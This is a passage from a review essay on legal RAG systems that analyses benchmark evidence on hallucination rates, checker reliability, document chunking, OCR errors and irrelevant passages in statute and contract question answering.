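In each row of the table, the four shares add up to 100%, give or take rounding. They do so in 15 of the 16 runs, and the remaining one adds up to 99.4%. This follows from the definitions, because a claim either matches the reference answer or is incorrect, and an incorrect claim came from a relevant passage, an irrelevant one or none:

$$\text{NS}_{r}+\text{NS}_{i}+\text{H}=100\%-\text{precision}$$

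Noise sensitivity breaks down the gap between the answer and the reference answer by source. It does not separately measure how often noise misled the generator. A generator that stays close to its passages adds little that isn't in them, so if most of those passages are relevant, nearly everything it adds beyond the reference answer must be counted as relevant noise.

The measure counts even true statements as incorrect if the reference answer leaves them out. In the invented answer above, the duties to record the breach and to explain a late notice are both good law, but both count as incorrect. *Noise Sensitivity*, the page on this measure in the documentation for Ragas, a toolkit that developers use to test RAG systems, gives a similar example about an Indian insurance company. One statement in the answer, that the company contributes to the country's financial stability, comes from a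 relevant passage. It counts as incorrect because the reference answer doesn't mention it, so the score is one in three.

Ru and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reference answer is complete. This assumption is weak for ClaimRAG-LAW because GPT-4 wrote many of the reference answers from a single excerpt from a law, so they would omit related provisions elsewhere in that law.

Longer answers make the relevant noise worse. Das and colleagues split 63 of the GDPR reference answers into 520 claims, or 8.3 per answer. In their follow-up study, the answers of BM25 with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims. If each reference claim could match only one claim in the answer, precision could not be much above 8.3/17.9, or 46%, and it was actually 49.6%. On the civil code, the reference answers had 5.0 claims and the system's answers 7.5, which gives a ceiling of 67%, and precision was 66.4%.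 These estimates are rough because the reference claims come only from the questions that needed one stretch of law, and one reference claim can match several claims in an answer. Still, they suggest that for this system the length of the answers could account for nearly all of the relevant noise.

The comparison between generators also suggests that relevant noise is a poor measure of careless reading. GPT-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, so such a measure should separate them, yet on the GDPR with BM25 their relevant noise was almost identical, at 47.5% and 48.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that their wordiest generator's unmatched claims were mostly too detailed or beside the point, which supports the same conclusion.

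Answer length can't explain all of the relevant noise, though. E5 with GPT-4 wrote 6.9 claims per answer on the GDPR, fewer than the reference answers contained, yet 28.8% of them, about two per answer, were relevant noise. In some of these claims, GPT-4 may have given a neighbouring rule instead of the one the user needed, while others may be true and useful. The obvious next experiment is to read the claims and check, which nobody has done.

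A further difficulty for this view is that the misreading its supporters fear most, applying Article 33's 72-hour deadline to customer notification, also counts as a hallucination here. Relevant noise consists of claims that the passage does support. Some of these claims are real mistakes. For example, if the retriever returned the Council's negotiating position, that passage would probably count as relevant because it confirms that companies must notify the regulator, and an answer of 96 hours copied from it would be relevant noise. But the score gives a harmless extra sentence the same weight as a wrong deadline.

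The low figures for irrelevant passages are more trustworthy. They also include true but unnecessary statements, so if the checker is reliable, 1.4% and 3.7% are high estimates of how much misleading material GPT-5 took from BM25's irrelevant passages. However, neighbouring passages overlap, so a relevant and an irrelevant passage can support the same claim. The shares only add up to 100% if the software puts each claim in one group, and if it always chooses the relevant one, the irrelevant figures are a little too low. Each test also searched a single law, so none of the irrelevant passages came from a repealed statute or another country's law. A later section covers studies that add misleading passages on purpose, which test their effect more directly.

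### The checker, the expert and GPT-4

All of these figures depend on how accurately RefChecker judges whether one text supports another. It reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, and labels it as entailed by the text, contradicted by it, or neutral if the text doesn't settle the matter. Hu and colleagues tested it on about 11,000 hand-labelled claims from general subjects and listed law among the fields still to explore. With GPT-4 as the checking model, it chose the right label 77% of the time when the text was a set of retrieved web pages. Hu and colleagues also warned that the three-part format loses information. "Trump, president of, US" was true in 2018 and false in 2022, but the format has no place for the date. It also has no obvious place for "where feasible" or for the person a company has to notify, so a checker could accept "controller, must notify within,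 72 hours" as support for a claim about customers.

Das and colleagues ran the first check of RefChecker on their own legal material, comparing its labels for 838 claims with those an expert assigned by hand. F1 is low if RefChecker misses many claims of a given type or wrongly flags many others as that type.

| Label | GDPR: claims | GDPR: F1 (%) | Civil code: claims | Civil code: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
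| Entailed | 295 | 78.6 | 284 | 85.7 |
| Neutral | 151 | 70.1 | 77 | 57.5 |
| Contradicted | 7 | 4.4 | 24 | 28.1 |

The percentages behind the 4.4% imply that RefChecker flagged about 38 GDPR claims as contradictions but found only one of the seven real ones. On the civil code, it flagged about 33 and found eight of the 24 real ones. With so few real contradictions, these scores are very imprecise, but a checker that is wrong about three quarters or more of the contradictions it reports is no use for finding false statements of law.

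This distorts the noise figures less than one might expect, because they depend only on a yes-or-no judgment of whether a text supports a claim. RefChecker is better at that judgment, though it missed 27% of the supported claims on the GDPR and 18% on the civil code. A missed match with the reference answer makes a correct claim look incorrect, and a missed match with a passage makes noise look like hallucination.

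Relying on a single expert is also a weakness, since there were no other labels to compare with theirs. A second expert should check one result in particular. The 838 claims came from reference answers that the expert had already approved as correct, yet the same expert found that the source text did not support 228 of them and contradicted another 31. Perhaps many of the 228 are harmless additions, but the 31 contradictions are hard to explain in a benchmark that treats the reference answer as complete and correct. The figures for splitting answers into claims are also inconsistent. Das and colleagues report that 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but the dataset totals give 838 out of 968, or 87%.

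Using GPT-4 to write the questions and reference answers probably biased the results in two ways. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour GPT models, since the reference answers will include the sort of detail that GPT-4 includes. It may also favour BM25, because a question written from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. BM25 found 82% to 86% of the reference claims on the GDPR, against 65% to 67% for E5. Butler and Butler wrote their questions to avoid this overlap.

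### How many answers contain a hallucination

Lawyers care about the share of answers they can use as they stand, which the percentage of hallucinated claims doesn't show. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) also reports how many of the same answers contain at least one hallucinated claim. For BM25 with GPT-5, only 1.5% of claims on the GDPR and 1.2% on the civil code were hallucinated, but 20.1% and 8.3% of answers contained at least one. The worst results were 48.3% of answers on the GDPR, for E5 with Llama, and 45.8% on the civil code, for BM25 with Llama.

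Most of the affected answers had only one or two hallucinated claims. Of the 30 GDPR answers from BM25 with GPT-5 that contained any, 15 had one, 11 had two, and one had five. E5 with GPT-5 produced the answers with the most, one with eight and another with nine. Longer answers have more claims that could be hallucinated. E5 with GPT-4 hallucinated twice as large a share of its GDPR claims as BM25 with GPT-5, but its answers were less than half as long, and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim was the same, 20.1%.

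The poor score of BM25 with Llama on the civil code may not be due to Llama. BM25 picks passages before the generator runs, so its claim recall should be the same with every generator. On the civil code, however, it was about 65% with Llama and Mixtral and about 90% with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Either the systems received different passages or something went wrong in the scoring. Das and colleagues don't explain the difference. With E5, whose claim recall was steady at about 80%, the gap between generators was smaller. Llama hallucinated in 32.1% of its civil code answers, GPT-5 in 22.0%, Mixtral in 13.7% and GPT-4 in 9.5%.

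The same anomaly affects the results by type of user. The expert had sorted the questions by whether a citizen, a civil officer with some legal knowledge or a legal expert would be likely to ask them. Citizens' questions had the lowest hallucination rate of the three groups in 12 of the 16 runs, although Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly hard. BM25 with GPT-5, for example, hallucinated in 2.9% of its answers to citizens on the civil code and 11.7% of its answers to experts. The exceptions were E5 with Mixtral on the GDPR and three runs with BM25 on the civil code, two of which had the unexplained drop in retrieval. One of the three, BM25 with Llama, hallucinated in 80.0% of its answers to citizens and 26.2% of its answers to experts. The groups are also small, with only 20 citizens' questions on the GDPR, and nobody tested how real citizens phrase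 their questions.

To test whether the findings depended on GPT-4 having written the questions, Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 new ones, 71 on each law, and ran six of the eight systems on them. Llama again did badly, with hallucinations in 25% to 42% of its answers. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over, but the best system on the original questions, BM25 with GPT-5, lost its lead. Its hallucination rate on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, the same as that of E5 with Llama. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest rates, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. E5 also had a lower rate than BM25 with every generator on both laws, whereas it had a lower rate in only half of the original comparisons. This would be expected if GPT-4's questions had helped BM25 by echoing the wording of the law.

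### Questions that assume something false

A user may ask how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption first. The retrieved passages will almost certainly be only partly relevant, discussing assessments and safeguards at length without mentioning a registry. A generator that relies on both the passages and the user's assumption can easily combine them into an answer that treats the registry requirement as real.

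The original benchmark had only 13 of these questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code, so one answer could move a rate by 12.5 or 20 points. GPT-5 with BM25 had no hallucinations on any of them. The new set has 26 on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. These are the shares of answers that contained at least one hallucinated claim:

| System | GDPR (%) | Civil code (%) |
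|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 53.9 | 41.9 |
| E5 + Llama | 30.8 | 54.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

False-premise questions had a higher error rate than general research questions on the same law in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although several of the gaps are only a point or two. GPT-5 no longer had a perfect record, and it did worse than GPT-4 with both retrievers on both laws. These results may partly reflect how errors were measured. A correct reply has to say that the law does not require something, and statutes seldom list what they do not require. If the reference answer words this differently or in less detail, the checker may find no support for a correct reply. GPT-5 also wrote longer answers than GPT-4, which gave it more chances to make errors. Even so, accepting a false premise is a failure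 of the generator, and better search can't be relied on to prevent it, because the only evidence against the premise may be that the law doesn't mention the supposed requirement.

### Why some strict rates are higher than the ordinary ones

Das and colleagues also report "strict" hallucination rates, which count only claims that the checker labelled as contradicted. They define the ordinary rates as covering both neutral and contradicted claims, so by these definitions the strict rate cannot be higher. Yet the strict share of claims is higher in 13 of 28 comparisons across the two sets of questions. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the original civil code questions, the ordinary rate is 1.2% of claims and the strict rate is 6.1%.

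The ordinary figures use a different definition from the one in the text. On the original questions, all 16 are identical to the hallucination rates in ClaimRAG-LAW, which are the shares of claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports. That count leaves out any claim that at least one passage supports, but the strict count seems to have no such exemption. Das and colleagues don't specify which text a claim has to contradict. If contradicting the reference answer or any single passage is enough, a claim can be in the strict count but not the ordinary one. An answer of 96 hours, copied from the Council's negotiating position, would be such a claim, since one passage supports it and Article 33 contradicts it.

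False alarms from the checker would have the same effect, and there were probably many, because RefChecker was wrong about roughly 97% of the contradictions it flagged on the GDPR and 76% on the civil code. The published figures can't separate the two causes. On the expert's GDPR questions, E5 with GPT-4 had an ordinary rate of 4.2%, or three answers out of 71, and a strict rate of 18.3%, or 13 answers. At least ten answers therefore contained a claim that the checker flagged as contradicting the law but the ordinary count left out. Only a lawyer reading those ten answers could establish whether they would have misled a client.

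## The view that badly prepared documents are the root of the problem

Those who blame document preparation think many errors arise before anyone searches. The software that prepares the documents may create a passage that runs from Article 33 of the GDPR into Article 34, separate a rule from its exception, drop the name of a contract or misread a digit. The retriever and the generator work only from the resulting text and can't check it against the original page.

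### A clause without its contract

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) usually names the parties in its first lines and afterwards calls them "the Disclosing Party" and "the Recipient". If software cuts the agreement into passages of 500 characters, about 80 words, only the first one or two may contain the names. A later clause that lets the recipient develop similar information independently then looks much like the same clause in hundreds of other NDAs, and its embedding can't be used to tell which agreement it came from.

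Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how badly this misleads a retriever. They used *LegalBench-RAG*, a test set that Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) built from four collections in which legal experts had already marked clauses. It tests only retrieval, with 6,858 questions on 714 commercial contracts, merger agreements, NDAs and privacy policies. Each question names a document and asks about one point in it, and the answer key gives the file and the exact characters that contain the answer.

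Reuter and colleagues define document-level retrieval mismatch (DRM) as the share of the top *k* passages that come from the wrong document:

$$\text{DRM}@k=\frac{\text{passages in the top }k\text{ from the wrong document}}{k}$$

If a lawyer asks about one NDA and eight of the ten retrieved passages come from other NDAs, the mismatch is 80%. In a pool of 362 NDAs, a standard RAG system had a mismatch of over 95%. Picking passages at random would give about 99.7% if the agreements were of similar length, so the retriever was only slightly better than chance at finding the agreement named in the question.

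Short documents inflate the mismatch rate, because a search can return more passages than the right document contains. The NDAs in LegalBench-RAG average 10,673 characters, or about 22 passages, so a search that returns 64 passages must take at least 42 from other agreements. The mismatch is then 66% even if the search finds the whole of the right agreement, though that is still well below 95%. The size of the pool is also unclear, because Pipitone and Houir Alami count only 95 NDAs in the benchmark. They left out documents that no question asks about, which may account for the difference, but Reuter and colleagues don't explain it.

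One example question asks whether the recipient under Evelozcity's NDA may independently develop information similar to the confidential material. The top retrieved passage was the title of a different company's NDA. The right clause was in the collection, but it used the word "Recipient" and never mentioned Evelozcity.

### Putting the name back

Reuter and colleagues tested a cheap remedy. GPT-4o mini, a language model, writes one summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the software puts it at the top of every passage from that document before computing the embedding. The summary of the Evelozcity agreement gave the company's name and said that the agreement protected information shared at a meeting. With this summary added, the top-ranked passage was the clause on independent development.

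Across the four types of document, the summaries roughly halved the share of passages retrieved from the wrong document, and the retrieved text contained more of the relevant wording. In the best-balanced set-up, 19.3% of passages still came from the wrong document, averaged over searches that returned between 1 and 64 passages. NDAs and privacy policies remained the hardest. Lengthening the summary to 300 characters reduced the share of relevant text found from 41.8% to 37.8%. Reuter and colleagues suspect that a strong summary can outweigh the clause beneath it, because one embedding represents both.

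That may also explain a result they hadn't expected. With two legal experts, they wrote a more detailed prompt for NDAs and privacy policies, asking for summaries that listed features such as the parties, the exclusions and the governing law. A lawyer could tell one NDA from another much more easily with these summaries, but they didn't improve the search overall. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned its standard opening paragraph instead of the relevant part. Adding keyword search, which should favor documents with a matching company name, cut the mismatch only from 19.3% to 18.2% at the heaviest weighting, and the share of retrieved text that was relevant fell from 11.0% to 8.2%.

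How far these gains carry over to legal work depends on the questions in LegalBench-RAG. Many ask for a yes or no, such as whether a contract includes a right of first refusal. They are adapted from LegalBench, an older test in which a model classifies a single clause. The yes-or-no form doesn't make the search easier, because LegalBench-RAG scores only whether the retriever found the clause. But each question has its answer in exactly one document, and the user already knows which one. Zhao and colleagues list the benchmark under questions about documents, as opposed to legal research. A lawyer who asks which of a client's NDAs allow independent development isn't looking for a single document, so the mismatch rate would not be meaningful.

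The way the questions name documents probably also makes the remedy look better than it would in practice. GPT-4o mini wrote both the summaries and the descriptions that identify each document in the questions, so the two are likely to share wording. A lawyer may instead write "the Evelozcity deal" or not name the agreement at all. When a user does name it, a system could restrict the search to that file, but Reuter and colleagues don't compare their remedy with this simpler fix.

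Summaries also carry a legal risk. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a paper on prompting models with long legal documents, warns that a summary of deliberately vague wording may force one interpretation on it. This does little harm if the summary only guides the search, but if it stays in the passage that the generator reads, the generator may treat a machine's paraphrase as part of the contract. Reuter and colleagues didn't generate answers, so their results can't show whether this happens or whether lower mismatch leads to fewer wrong answers.

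### Cutting by length or by clause

When a statute is divided up for search, the usual worry is that a cut will fall in the middle of a rule. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compares 21 ways of dividing and indexing the German Civil Code, which has about 2,400 sections. The researchers used 525 questions based on laypeople's problems, such as a tenant's trouble recovering a deposit after a change of landlord. They traced each piece of text the search matched back to its section and counted how many of the relevant sections were in the top ten.

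Indexing each subsection separately found 47% of the relevant sections, and indexing whole sections found 46%. Indexing single sentences or single propositions did slightly worse, but not significantly. Every other method did significantly worse than indexing whole sections, and 256-token windows with a 64-token overlap did worst.

Dividing a statute into fixed windows can split a legal duty, as Prior and colleagues illustrate with Section 535, on leases. One sentence requires the landlord to provide the property in a suitable condition and to maintain it in that condition throughout the lease. The first window stops in the middle of the duty to maintain. The second overlaps with the first but starts too late to include the landlord, so neither window contains the whole duty.

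Long windows have the opposite fault, since they can cover several rules at once. *GAIus* (2025), which describes a legal assistant that indexes a civil code by article, reports an average of about 140 tokens per article. A 600-token passage would hold about four such articles, which fits the low precision that Das and colleagues found in their civil code passages. An embedding of four articles blends their subjects and may match none of them well.

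Using a language model to choose the boundaries was no better. In one example, the model split section 112 so that one passage gave minors full legal capacity for the business they have permission to run, while the exception for transactions that need a family court's approval was in another. Building this index took 9 to 12 hours, compared with 51 seconds for whole sections.

Prior and colleagues also tried putting a short machine-written note before each piece, much as Reuter and colleagues did with contracts. For the statute, the notes made the search worse. The two results are compatible if a note helps mainly by showing which document a passage comes from. The sections of the Civil Code all come from one document, and a note such as "lease law" would make dozens of neighbouring sections look more alike.

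The evidence for splitting documents at legal boundaries is good but limited. The answer key lists whole sections, which favours methods that index whole sections, and nobody generated answers from the results. Even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections. Much of that shortfall probably arises because tenants describe their problems in very different terms from a code that dates from 1900, and changing where the documents are split won't fix that.

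For contracts, the evidence is weaker. Pipitone and Houir Alami compared cutting every 500 characters with a "recursive" splitter, which tries to keep paragraphs and sentences whole, and concluded that the recursive splitter was better. But in their tables, fixed-length cutting did better for NDAs, commercial contracts and merger agreements, and worse only for privacy policies. For NDAs, the top eight passages contained 45.6% of the relevant text with fixed-length cutting and 25.0% with the recursive splitter. The results labelled as recursive cutting are almost identical to those labelled as fixed-length cutting with a reranker, so some of the labels may be wrong. Until someone reruns the test, it supports neither method.

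Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, tested 36 ways of splitting documents into passages in six fields. On legal texts, pairs of neighbouring paragraphs did best. For about 78% of questions, a model judged that at least one of the top five passages fully supported the reference answer, compared with about 54% for a method that starts a new passage wherever the meaning shifts. Cutting by a fixed number of characters was among the weakest methods across the six fields, but those passages were only 100 characters long, shorter than many legal sentences. A passage that short can rarely support a whole answer, so comparing fixed-length passages with paragraph pairs mixes the effect of respecting paragraphs with the effect of having more text.

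Even when a document is split perfectly into passages, cross-references remain unresolved. Section 437 of the German Civil Code sets out a buyer's remedies for defective goods largely by pointing to other sections, including 439, 440, 441, 323 and 326. A retriever that returns section 437 has found the right provision, but the generator still lacks the rules in those other sections. Prior and colleagues suggest copying the text of the referenced sections into the passage, but leave testing this to future work.

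### One clause before and after

Much of the damage happens earlier still, when software extracts plain text from a page. In this constructed example, clause 14.2 of a services agreement contains a small table that continues on the next page, and a footnote applies to the customer's notice periods. A careless extraction might produce this:

> 2. Either party may end this agreement without giving a reason, on the notice shown below. Annual fees Supplier (days) Customer (days) Under £100,000 30 602
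>
> CONFIDENTIAL 24
>
> £100,000 or more 90 1202
>
> 2 In the first year the customer may end the agreement only under clause 9.3.

Careful preparation would give something closer to this:

> Services agreement between Alder Ltd (supplier) and Brook Ltd (customer). Clause 14.2, ending the agreement without a reason.
>
> Either party may end this agreement without giving a reason, on the following notice. If annual fees are under £100,000, the supplier must give 30 days and the customer 60. If they are £100,000 or more, the supplier must give 90 days and the customer 120.
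>
> In the first year the customer may end the agreement only under clause 9.3. [Clause 9.3: The customer may end this agreement immediately if the supplier becomes insolvent.]

Suppose Brook pays £150,000 a year and asks in the eighth month how soon it can leave. It can't leave yet unless Alder becomes insolvent, and after the first year it must give 120 days' notice. In the first version, the footnote marker has run into the number of days, so 120 has become 1202, more than three years. A capable generator may still guess what happened. The "2" at the start is left over from "14.2", but it now looks like the number of the footnote at the end. The text refers to clause 9.3 without including it, and it doesn't identify the parties.

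The page header does the least harm here, unless the software treats it as the end of a passage. The next passage would then begin with "£100,000 or more 90 1202", without showing that the figures are days of notice or which party each one binds.

In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026), human annotators made many of these repairs to build a clean reference text. They removed headers and footers unless these carried real information, joined tables that ran over a page, and rejoined words hyphenated at line breaks. Some repairs create risks. An error made in turning a table into sentences, as in the second version, would look exactly like the contract's own wording, so a system that does this should keep a link to the original page.

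*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) includes a case in which software altered a legal paragraph number even though the page was clean. If "clause 9.3" becomes "clause 9.8", the sentence still reads normally.

### What scanning costs

Many contracts start as clean digital files but end up as scanned images. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a test of models on company financial reports, describes how the parties usually print the contract, sign it in ink and scan it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then has to turn the image back into text.

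Counting wrong characters, a common way to judge OCR, is a poor guide for law. Dropping the word "not" and its space from a 500-character clause leaves 99.2% of the characters correct but reverses the meaning. *ParseBench-2* (2026) more usefully ranks errors by severity. Its critical errors include a lost or added "not", a changed digit in a number or date, a misspelled name, and a plausible closing sentence that the page doesn't contain.

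The best figures for legal documents come from *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was later updated with newer models and commercial software. The researchers collected 1,261 PDFs from seven fields and prepared a corrected text of each. They then ran the same RAG systems on the corrected texts and on the output of six extraction tools. The legal part has 95 PDFs, many of them commercial contracts, and 1,143 questions. The search score is roughly the share of the needed evidence that the retrieved passages contained. The answer scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer, both when the generator was given the right page and when it worked from the retrieved passages.

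| Source of the legal text | Search | Answer from the right page | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 81.2 | 56.9 | 49.6 |
| Marker | 77.1 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| MinerU | 71.0 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76.4 | 53.9 | 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 69.6 | 50.9 | 44.9 |
| Nougat | 69.0 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| GOT | 62.1 | 43.3 | 41.1 |

With the two best tools, the whole system lost only 1.5 points on legal documents, the smallest loss in any of the seven fields. Across all fields, it lost 5 points with the best tool. Contracts are mostly dense typed text, with fewer charts and formulas to misread than a textbook or a financial report. With the weakest tool, the system lost 8.5 points, so the choice of software matters.

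These figures are evidence against the idea that preparation is the root of the problem. On hand-corrected text, the systems still scored only 49.6. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which penalises correct answers in different words, and the generators were small models from 2024. But poor extraction clearly wasn't the main cause. Butler and Butler had a clean manual with consistent headings, and their weaker retrievers still failed to find the listed passage for almost half the questions.

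However, average scores can hide rare errors with large consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" days and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with sixty days and $2,000. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The generated answer attributed this to drafting errors in the contract. Lawyers mark up drafts this way when they negotiate, so their working files will contain many such pages.

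The benchmark covers 570 difficult business documents, not specifically legal ones. On pages where formatting carries meaning, OCR software got 82.9% of the text right, but the systems answered only about 53% of questions correctly. The gap arises because people wrote the questions for these pages to refer to the formatting itself, such as underlined or red text. Giving the generator pictures of the pages instead of the text raised accuracy on these documents from 40% to 52% for one OCR tool, but lowered average accuracy across all document types from 74% to 53%.

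The problem is worse for old documents. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from historical books and newspapers, and asked the same questions about the raw OCR output and the corrected text. The table shows how often replies from Qwen2.5 72B, one of the larger models, contained the expected answer.

| Language | Typical share of wrong characters (%) | Corrected text (%) | Raw text (%) |
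|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.3 | 60.0 | 54.3 |
| French | 4.4 | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| German | 25.9 | 16.4 | 6.5 |

The French result is the most informative. About one wrong character in 23 was enough to lose a fifth of the expected answers. The English loss looks smaller, but GPT-3.5 produced the "corrected" text for most of the English questions. On 513 English questions with text corrected by people, a different model also lost about a fifth of the expected answers. The German figures are nearly useless because native speakers rated the correctness of the expected answers at 1.6 out of 5.

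Piryani and colleagues also compared having a model clean the text before answering with having it correct the answer afterwards. On those 513 questions, cleaning first raised exact matches from 9.4% to 12.3%, while correcting the answer left them at 9.2%. But their table shows that replies contained the expected answer less often after cleaning, 43.1% against 46.2%, which contradicts their conclusion that cleaning first is better on every measure. A model that repairs a garbled name from context can replace it with a more common one.

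None of these texts is a legal document, and the models received the right passage without having to search for it. The results probably carry over to old deeds, land records and judgments that exist only as scans, where the type and paper are similar. They are weak evidence about modern statutes that a publisher releases as digital text. In some of the lost answers, the model may have faithfully copied a misread name. A historian will recognise "Bürgermeistet" as "Bürgermeister", but a one-letter error in a party's name or a case number can make a legal database return nothing.

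No study seems to have isolated the effect of formatting errors on legal question answering. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They added formatting noise to clean text and found that it barely affected questions about plain text but did more harm to questions about tables, formulas and charts. However, they tested only stray bold marks, extra line breaks and changes of table format, not page headers, fused footnote markers or lost clause numbers, and they didn't report the results for law separately. To isolate the effect, a study could take one set of contracts, damage the headers, footnotes, numbering and tables one at a time, and have lawyers mark the answers to the same questions each time.

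## How much irrelevant or outdated passages lower accuracy

Suppose the prompt contains the right passage, Article 33 of the GDPR, along with five or six that don't answer the question. The three views predict different results. If finding the right passage decides everything, the extra ones should do little harm. If generators misuse the passages they are given, each plausible extra passage should lower accuracy somewhat. If poor preparation is the cause, most of the damage should come from passages that don't show their country, date or legal status. Noise sensitivity can't test these predictions, because it traces the claims in finished answers without comparing the same question with and without the noise. Testing them requires an experiment in which researchers add the noise themselves.

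### Near neighbours in the Chinese Criminal Law

*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on Chinese criminal cases. The generator received a description of the facts and had to predict the charge, the applicable articles of the Criminal Law and the length of the prison term, which is a narrower task than answering open questions. The researchers deliberately included many rare charges and many cases with several charges in the test set of 568 cases.

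At first the prompt contained only the correct articles for each case. The researchers then searched all 452 articles of the Criminal Law for those most similar to the correct ones and added them to the prompt. These distractors shared words such as "theft" or "fraud" with the correct article but set out a different offence or sentence.

| Documents in the prompt | Charge correct (%) | Articles correct (%) | Average error in prison term (months) |
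|---|---|---|---|
| Correct articles only | 42.8 | 74.7 | 24.3 |
| With 2 irrelevant documents | 34.9 | 57.2 | 27.7 |
| With 4 irrelevant documents | 32.9 | 51.1 | 28.4 |
| With 6 irrelevant documents | 29.8 | 46.8 | 31.7 |

Adding six distractors lowers the score on the articles by 27.9 points. The first two lower it by 17.5 points, the next two by 6.1, and the last two by 4.3. On the charge, the first two account for 7.9 of the 13.0 points lost.

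The steep start probably has two causes. The search picked the most similar articles first, so the first two distractors were the hardest to tell from the right one. The scoring also counts a list of articles as correct only if it matches the expected list exactly. When the prompt contains only the correct articles, a generator can get full marks by repeating them all, but a single distractor makes that approach fail. Part of the 17.5-point drop therefore reflects the change from copying a list to choosing from one. The number of distractors is also a little uncertain, because Chen and colleagues describe finding the top matches for each correct article. A case with two correct articles may have received four distractors in the row for two distractors.

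These figures probably come from Qwen3-8B, the paper's default generator, though the paper doesn't say which model produced them. Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the models a legal research company would use today, so the losses may be smaller in practice. Stronger models still find similar statutes difficult. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to identify the applicable statutes in groups that are easy to confuse. When such a group was relevant, it got the statutes exactly right only 58.57% of the time. It left out a statute that applied (39.39%) much more often than it chose a similar but inapplicable one (6.39%).

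Exact matching also gives zero to some answers that a client would find useful, such as an answer to the breach question that cites Article 33 but adds an unnecessary reference to Article 34. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) comes closer to ordinary legal research, with questions about US state labour law. The retriever put the right section among its top five results for 93% of the questions, but when the section was there, the model chose it only 77% of the time. The other four were ordinary search results, not passages chosen to be difficult. The study did not test the model with the right section alone, so noise may not explain all of the 23% of cases it missed.

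Chen and colleagues propose a checking step called the Auditor to filter out inapplicable articles of law. The system turns each article into a list of yes-or-no questions. For fraud, the questions are whether the defendant invented facts or hid the truth, whether the victim was mistaken as a result, and whether the victim gave up property because of the mistake. A language model answers them from the facts of the case. If the article doesn't apply, the system discards it along with the past cases and charges linked to it.

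Removing the Auditor from the full system lowered accuracy on the charge from 40.9% to 37.5%, a drop of 3.4 points. That is less than half the drop caused by two distractors, but the comparison is loose because the researchers tested the Auditor only on passages their own search had found, not on the distractors they had added. We therefore don't know how much of the 13-point loss the Auditor would undo. The full system took 46 seconds per case, compared with 6 and 11 seconds for two rival systems.

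The paper also has evidence that retrieval is a problem. Qwen3-8B listed the right articles in 34.8% of cases with an ordinary search, 35.9% with no documents, and 46.8% when the prompt contained the right articles and six distractors (the bottom row of the table). So missing the right article seems to lower accuracy more than surrounding it with wrong ones, although an ordinary search also returns irrelevant articles and its 34.8% reflects both problems.

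### Random passages and plausible ones

Those distractors were the articles of the Criminal Law closest to the correct one. Random text should be easier to ignore, and for a while it seemed to help. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) reported that adding random documents to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 35%.

The experiment used questions people had typed into Google and 21 million passages from Wikipedia. For each question, one "gold" passage contained the answer. A distracting passage ranked high in the search but lacked the answer, and a random passage came from anywhere in the collection. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse is distracting, and one about the history of Android phones is random.

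Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) answered 56.4% of questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one distracting passage lowered this to 42.8%, and adding 18 lowered it to 37.8%. Adding one random passage lowered accuracy to 48.6%, but with 14 it recovered to 58.6%, slightly above the original score. Accuracy recovered only when the gold passage was right next to the question. When it was at the far end of the prompt, 18 random passages cut accuracy to 34.7%. The 35% in the headline is a relative gain from a different test, in which the system used four real search results and accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%.

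In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the earlier results with the original settings, then examined those settings. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, the software cut every answer off after 15, and the model had to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer. Many wrong answers were refusals or sentences cut off halfway, and these failures were often more common when the prompt was short. Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone because most of its output was placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. They then used the models' normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the "NO-RES" instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage next to the question.

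| Model | Original settings: gold only | Original: with 14 random | Revised settings: gold only | Revised: with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

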